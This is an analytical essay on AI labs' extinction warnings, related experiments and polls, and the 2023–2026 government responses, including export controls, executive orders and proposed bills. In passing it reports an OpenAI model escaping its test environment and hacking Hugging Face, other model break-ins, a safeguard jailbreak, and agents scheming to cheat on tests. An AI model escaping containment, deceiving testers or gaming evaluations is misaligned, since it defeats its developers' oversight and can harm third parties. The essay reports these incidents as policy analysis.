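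The share prices of the labs' backers are a poor substitute. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so a 10% change in Anthropic's value would change the value of Google's stake by roughly $20 billion. That is under 1% of Google's market value of several trillion dollars, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's share price movement. SoftBank's 13% fall in September was large enough to notice, but it followed news about both pacing and OpenAI's delayed listing, so it is hard to attribute to either one.

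Anthropic's IPO shows only that the warnings did not put buyers off. The company sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. American IPOs have gained nearly a fifth on their first day on average since 1980, so a 17% rise is not a sign of unusual enthusiasm. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was also about 1,300% higher than a year earlier, which would explain strong demand whatever its leaders said about extinction.

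### Which explanations survive

Sincere belief fits the evidence better than the other explanations do. It explains why Altman, Musk and Amodei expressed worries before they had much to sell, why researchers risked shares or confronted a funder, and why the warnings continued after the IPO. The evidence of sincerity is stronger for researchers and OpenAI's early founders than for the people who run the two companies now. The current leaders' private messages from 2026 could change this assessment, and some of those messages may come out in court through the antitrust suit over the labs' calls for a slowdown.

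The evidence fits the view that leaders believe the danger is real and also find that a reputation for taking it seriously attracts customers and staff. Marketing alone is a poor explanation for the warnings, because it would require years of pretence in private and doesn't easily explain why a share prospectus plays the danger down. Fear of lawsuits explains the form of the prospectus but not the essays. These records contain little evidence about whether labs want to burden rivals or head off stricter laws, because those motives show up in what companies lobby for.

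The race explanation has the most direct written support. In his May 2015 email, Altman wondered whether anyone could stop AI, and within three sentences said he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. Fear of the technology was a reason for him, and later for Anthropic's founders, to develop it, so proof that a lab's leaders are sincerely afraid is not evidence that they will slow down.

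## Experiments and surveys on how warnings affect the public and legislators

A lab's warning can lead to law through public pressure only if people hear it and find it persuasive. Experimenters can test persuasion by showing a message to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see it. Nobody appears to have tested a frontier lab's own warning this way with the lab's name attached. The closest experiments used news headlines about extinction, messages from scientists and journalists, and emails from a think tank.

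### The distraction criticism

Critics of the labs often say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Britain's House of Lords took a similar position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would give labs another motive for talking about extinction.

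Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the criticism that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

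Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the change the existential-risk headlines produced compared with the control group. The P value in brackets, corrected for the number of hypotheses, is the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

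| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines changed nobody's mind.

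The headlines raised concern about existential harm by about a quarter of a point, and concern about immediate harm mostly stayed level or rose. The exception was the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in June, which had a larger sample. The uncorrected June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. If extinction headlines distract individual readers at all, the effect is probably small. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

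However, a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between dangers that a person can rate highly at the same time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic's policies neglect ordinary chatbot errors is also about an institution's priorities, so headline experiments can't answer it. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, which the control group had lived through too.

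*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims that critics must prove to show that talk of extinction distracts institutions. A critic who says it does so by increasing hype and investment must show that both rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the rise came at the expense of work on current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted investment, which then made people worry more about extinction. A researcher could test whether work on current harms suffered by counting grants and enforcement cases on, say, algorithmic discrimination before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

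Messages about present harms may win more public support than warnings about existential risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

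### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Models of cheap talk predict that a listener will discount a message from someone who gains by being believed. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps or harms the environment, in a message attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read no message. The study found little sign that readers distinguish between messengers, although neither messenger had much to gain by being believed.

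On a scale from −100 to 100, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 in the control group. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the choice of messenger affected only how much participants wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

In the same experiment, the negative message lowered participants' stated intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points, but had no clear effect on their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription. It also made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. If warnings about extinction have similar effects, they are poor advertising to consumers, though investors may respond differently.

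Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of the labs' own warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in July and August, in which liberal and conservative Americans recorded their reactions while listening to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

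OpenAI had disclosed that escape itself, so the comparison suggests that a lab persuades people better with an incident report than with a prediction from its chief executive. The evidence is weak because Engagious did not randomise anything and changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. The participants also supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A safety law may therefore lose little support if a warning fails to convince people of the danger.

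### Self-criticism and trust

A lab that admits to dangers might gain trust for its candour or lose trust because of the dangers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on the use of language models for health information. The 384 participants who read a structured account of the risks rated their trust in the models at 2.73 on average, compared with 3.13 for the 116 who did not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Participants' confidence in deciding when to rely on a model did not change significantly.

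That is a moderately large loss of trust in a product. Trust in the company could still rise, since people may think better of a seller that admits a problem while buying less from it. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing development and say a slowdown would help build trust in the models. These users were predicting their own reaction, which people often do badly. They were also judging a slowdown, which would require the companies to give something up, rather than a statement.

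Greater trust in a lab could weaken the demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of survey data, found that people who see more risk in AI are more likely to support slowing it down, while people who trust companies to develop it safely are less likely to. These are correlations, but if they reflect causes, a warning that frightens people and also makes the company seem honest would raise support for a slowdown through fear and lower it through trust. This would suit a company that wanted a reputation for caution without strict regulation, but no experiment has shown that lab warnings have these effects.

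### What gets a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment with more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to send the offices emails about AI under the think tank's name. Some offices received a story, others received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked on a link to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

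Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that either works better. Both figures are relative, so if 5% of the control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, gives examples of the stories, including the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. It also reports that ethical arguments engaged legislators of both parties as effectively as economic arguments did. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

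This suggests that a legislator who ignores a lab's technical report may open its email about one incident. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports a similar result from five randomised trials on substance use, each with thousands of emails. But a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote for a bill. The emails in the AI experiment also came from a non-partisan think tank with no model to sell, and few legislators in 2021 had heard much about AI. By 2026 they were hearing about it constantly, so another email would probably have less effect.

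### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before Anthropic published its slowdown post on June 4, 2026. In an August 2023 YouGov poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow it down, according to a digest by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll. Similar questions appear in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and an Economist/YouGov poll covered in TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from after the summer's warnings.

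| Survey | When | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30 to August 4, 2025 | Favour a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17 to 23, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Ipsos, in Public Citizen | March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% |
| Economist/YouGov, in TechRadar | May 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 71% |
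| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24 to 28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |

There is no sign of a surge in worry. The September figure is one point above Pew's in February, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of about three points. The two polls are also hard to compare, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", which is higher than the September figure. Worry probably didn't fall, though, since unsure people who have to pick an answer may well choose "about right".

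Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. They worried much more, however, about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, a position close to what Altman and Amodei were asking for that month. In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), 54% of those who opposed a pause said that more competition from China would be a major problem.

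Trust in companies was already low. According to Pew, 8% of Americans in February had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Both trust questions were about businesses in general, so they can't show whether people trusted the labs that gave warnings more than the ones that didn't.

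Several people have nevertheless blamed public hostility on warnings. David Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning consumers against AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April, argues that the labs' leaders helped create the hostility by describing AI for a decade as a threat to human existence. Both accounts are plausible, but other causes contributed. By May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) was attributing the backlash to fears about jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment.

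Even a clear jump in the September polls would not have shown that the summer's statements caused it. The models' break-ins became public in the same months. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that President Trump was arguing against a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in major midterm races. A poll can measure only the combined effect of the statements and these other influences. Public opinion can also affect what the labs say. In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote, partly in response to the public's mood, that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

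Many people may never have heard the warnings. If most of Engagious's participants did not know about the Hugging Face incident, probably even fewer Americans had read an essay by Amodei. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same question every day and comparing the answers given just before and just after a major warning. They would also need to ask whether respondents had heard the warning.

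### The missing experiment

The 2023 extinction statement would suit a direct test of whether a warning's source changes its effect, because lab leaders and AI scientists signed the same sentence. Researchers could truthfully tell one group that lab leaders had signed it and another that scientists had. A third group would read it without names, and a fourth would read nothing. To test a government warning too, researchers would need an official text with much the same meaning.

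If the lab leaders persuaded more people than the scientists did, that would suggest readers treat the statement as an admission against interest. If they persuaded fewer, readers probably suspect marketing. Other groups could read a lab's incident report, or learn of Anthropic's training delay, to test whether evidence or sacrifice makes a warning more persuasive. Researchers should measure trust in the company, intention to use its products and support for specific laws, and ask again a few weeks later.

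An experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. Hoes and Gilardi had around 1,200 per group in their last experiment, so the cost would not be prohibitive. A think tank could run a smaller version by email with state legislators, then check a year later which of them had sponsored or voted for an AI bill.

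## What governments did after the warnings

Government decisions are easier to trace than public opinion because officials explain them in hearings, speeches, statutes and letters. For each measure since 2023, we can ask whether officials cited a lab's statement, whether they had started work before it, and whether an incident explains the decision better. A citation alone is weak evidence that the statement influenced the decision, since a politician who already wants a law will quote anyone who supports it. But if officials had nearly finished a measure before a warning, the warning can't have caused it.

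### The first response, in 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He proposed that companies meet licensing and testing requirements before releasing models, as DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported, and that a new federal agency issue the licences. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, praised him for "calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise" of AI and said, "That's the reason why we wanted you to be here today," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

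Few officials have credited a company's warnings as directly as Blumenthal did, but he credited them only as the reason for inviting Altman. His own list of dangers included disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning, and his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. He wanted to act because Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Later in the hearing he read aloud Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. PBS saw no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress, and noted that Altman and other chief executives had gone to the White House earlier that month because of public concern. Congress has not passed a licensing law in the three and a half years since.

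In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models for security before release, share information about risks and protect their systems from theft. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the US privacy group EPIC, notes that the White House had announced new work on responsible AI two months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk in January. The administration was therefore already working on AI when the extinction statement appeared on May 30. Meta made the same commitments as its rivals although its leaders had not signed that statement, which suggests that pressure from the White House mattered more than a company's own warnings.

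President Biden made one of those promises mandatory on October 30, 2023. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that faked images and cloned voices had alarmed the president, and that a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as its villain had then added to his concern.

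On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The labs had not withdrawn their warnings, so the election explains the reversal.

Britain is the best example from 2023 of a warning that led a government to act. No AI disaster had happened that could explain what it did. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech on October 26 he quoted the extinction statement in full and announced a government institute to test frontier models. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union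 declared that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

But Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, a month before he met the three executives, and that taskforce became the institute. He also attributed the extinction statement to leading experts, without singling out companies. Many of the signatories were academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, so the labs can claim only part of the credit. The institute had no power to demand access to models and has depended on companies to grant it.

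### How voluntary disclosure became compulsory

The labs' written policies influenced law more than their speeches did. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The evaluators who later founded METR had developed the idea and advised the company. That December, Anthropic's chief science officer told a Senate forum that such policies could be "a valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation", and that senior British officials had already called on other developers to propose something similar (Kaplan, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

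California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks. In the bill's findings, legislators cited the companies' conduct more than their warnings. They wrote that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

Admissions about particular models also played a part. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In their final report of June 2025, they cited system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that models were becoming more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had been working on the subject since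 before those system cards existed, so the cards strengthened the case for a law he already wanted.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure instead.

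The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before the labs' best-known warnings, and its draft said almost nothing about general-purpose models. National governments added such models to the draft in late 2022, and the European Parliament wrote stricter duties for them after ChatGPT became popular. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address and attributed it to AI developers as well as academics. Negotiators settled the final duties that December. Her speech shows that the warning had reached the Commission's leadership, but ChatGPT's success explains the new duties at least as well, since the Parliament had voted for its version in June, before the speech.

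| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it | Regulator can see it; the public may get only a summary |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Developer must publish a summary | Developer must publish a summary | Goes mainly to the regulator |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the regulator without undue delay |
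| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California did the most to turn the labs' public practices into legal duties. The EU asks for more thorough assessment and can impose far larger fines, but much of what it collects stays confidential. Neither covers everything that labs have chosen to disclose. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July 2026 injured nobody, so both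 companies may have disclosed more than the state required.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 40 technology companies, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed on television that they "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

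Senior officials had never reacted so quickly to a lab's statement about its own model. They had probably learned more from Anthropic in private than from its announcement, since the company had been discussing the model's abilities with the government. Anthropic's claim was also easier to believe than a forecast, because companies with access to Mythos could check whether the flaws it found were real.

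The warning also made officials want to use Mythos. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of their dispute over military uses of its models. Yet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Amodei about Mythos on April 17, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026). Bessent joined them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model, partly to strengthen their defences. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

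Officials were also considering a formal system for vetting models. On May 6 Hassett said future models that create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 was narrower (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). It gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release, while the earlier draft had reportedly given it 90.

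In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told agencies to design classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access and work with it to select the trusted partners who receive the model next. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It doesn't mention Anthropic or Mythos, but Hassett's remarks and the dates leave little doubt that Mythos prompted it.

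Part of the system already existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after release, and that some tasks in the order resemble tasks in Biden's order. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against attacks. The announcement of Mythos therefore led Trump to revive a type of oversight he had revoked, but only for hacking. He made no provision for models that escape control or build their successors, although the labs had warned about both.

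### The forced withdrawal

On June 10, Amodei asked for much more: compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Two days later, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had safeguards against misuse so that the public could use it. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the administration it had found a jailbreak, a way to get around those safeguards. A US official said the government then ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said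 the company got a call at 1 p.m. on June 12 giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials said they had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company switched the models off for everyone because it had no effective way to check users' nationality.

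The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer has probably not received an export, because they never see the model's parameters or code. The department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

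The Commerce Department's best reply would be that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, so giving them access amounts to releasing it. Anthropic had often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs did this. A warning it issued to protect its models could therefore have helped the government justify taking them away.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Security experts led by Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's research, made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that AI had been finding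 bugs and producing working attacks "at superhuman levels since last year" (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon's report was the immediate cause of the withdrawal, but Anthropic's warnings in April probably made officials take the report more seriously. Anthropic had told them that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous, and only Fable's safeguards separated the public from the same model. In June it told them that this jailbreak unlocked nothing exceptional. Both statements can be true, but the earlier warnings gave officials reason to doubt Anthropic's reassurance.

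The main rival explanation is bad relations between Anthropic and the administration. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first refused to treat the problem as real. A source close to the company denied this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the feud made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

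On June 26, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Nolan reported that officials had decided the model had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI was not in a comparable dispute with the administration, so the models' abilities mattered regardless of who built them. Anthropic's feud with the administration may explain why the government ordered Anthropic to act but only asked OpenAI, although OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

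Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on procedures for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Amodei had asked for a legal power to block models under published standards, but the government blocked these models without such standards.

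Critics on the right and the left described the result as in effect a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that OpenAI waited for government approval before its broad launch of GPT-5.6. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

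### Proposals after the break-ins

On July 23 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to build models so that people can slow, suspend or shut them down if they pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape and attack on Hugging Face two days earlier, and Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* linked the bill to that disclosure. Members of Congress rarely write a bill in two days, so the disclosure may have influenced the bill's timing more than the decision to write it.

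Incidents had a clearer effect on state legislators. On September 3 the sponsors of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, cited reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these incidents a "warning shot" and did not cite any executive's prediction. But they borrowed the labs' vocabulary and their idea of a joint slowdown, so much of the proposed remedy came from the companies. The sponsors also admitted that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

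The White House at first rejected the labs' September calls for pacing. On September 14, the day after Altman endorsed the idea, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

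His tone changed more than his policy. Persistent warnings may have contributed, but he also faced midterm elections while large majorities of Americans supported safety standards for AI companies. He had reason to sound calm about AI because technology shares were falling, but also to sound less dismissive after the summer's break-ins. His remarks don't show which of these mattered most.

By December 4, members of Congress had three broader proposals to consider, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones, and each would let states keep stricter laws.

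| Proposal | Main feature | Main weakness or delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluation and power to block | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Not yet law, and at odds with the president's stated position |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |

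The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the labs asked for, since Amodei had proposed both embedded evaluators and legal limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work inside the firms they supervise, so the drafters could have taken the idea of embedded evaluators from them. The limit on capability growth is the provision most likely to have come from the companies, because it has no such precedent in American law and the labs had been proposing one since Altman and his colleagues suggested it in 2023. The draft also goes beyond the labs' requests by making developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties.

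### Inquiries and a lawsuit

A company's admission can also become evidence against it. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their models. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

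Staying silent might not have protected OpenAI. Nolan found that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by searching its own records, so regulators might never have heard of them if the company had stayed silent. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could put such tests beyond the Commission's reach. If they are wrong, Anthropic's maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, based on the annual revenue it was on course for in August.

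If regulators punish labs that disclose incidents and cannot detect labs that don't, a careful lawyer will advise silence. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Compulsory reporting is another solution, because it makes hiding an incident legally risky too. This is a reason to define reportable incidents broadly enough to include a break-in that hurts nobody.

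On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so each lab may independently decide to slow down, even if its rivals do the same, but the labs may not agree to do it together. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough.

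Under this rule, a promise to slow down only if rivals do the same can look to an antitrust lawyer like an invitation to collude. The subscribers can quote the September statements, in which Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing within about a day of each other.

A safety motive may not protect the labs either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, and the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence. But the subscribers must show that an agreement harmed them, and their case is weak on this point because the labs kept releasing new models that autumn. If they won, a court would triple their damages.

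Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right that a lab can test its models, admit outside evaluators or delay a release without a waiver, because it can do these things without consulting anyone. But Amodei's request makes sense for a shared limit on the pace of development, which requires competitors to agree. The request also fits the theory that labs are trying to escape a race, since a company that only wanted publicity would gain little from a waiver, though critics could answer that companies hoping to form a cartel would want one too.

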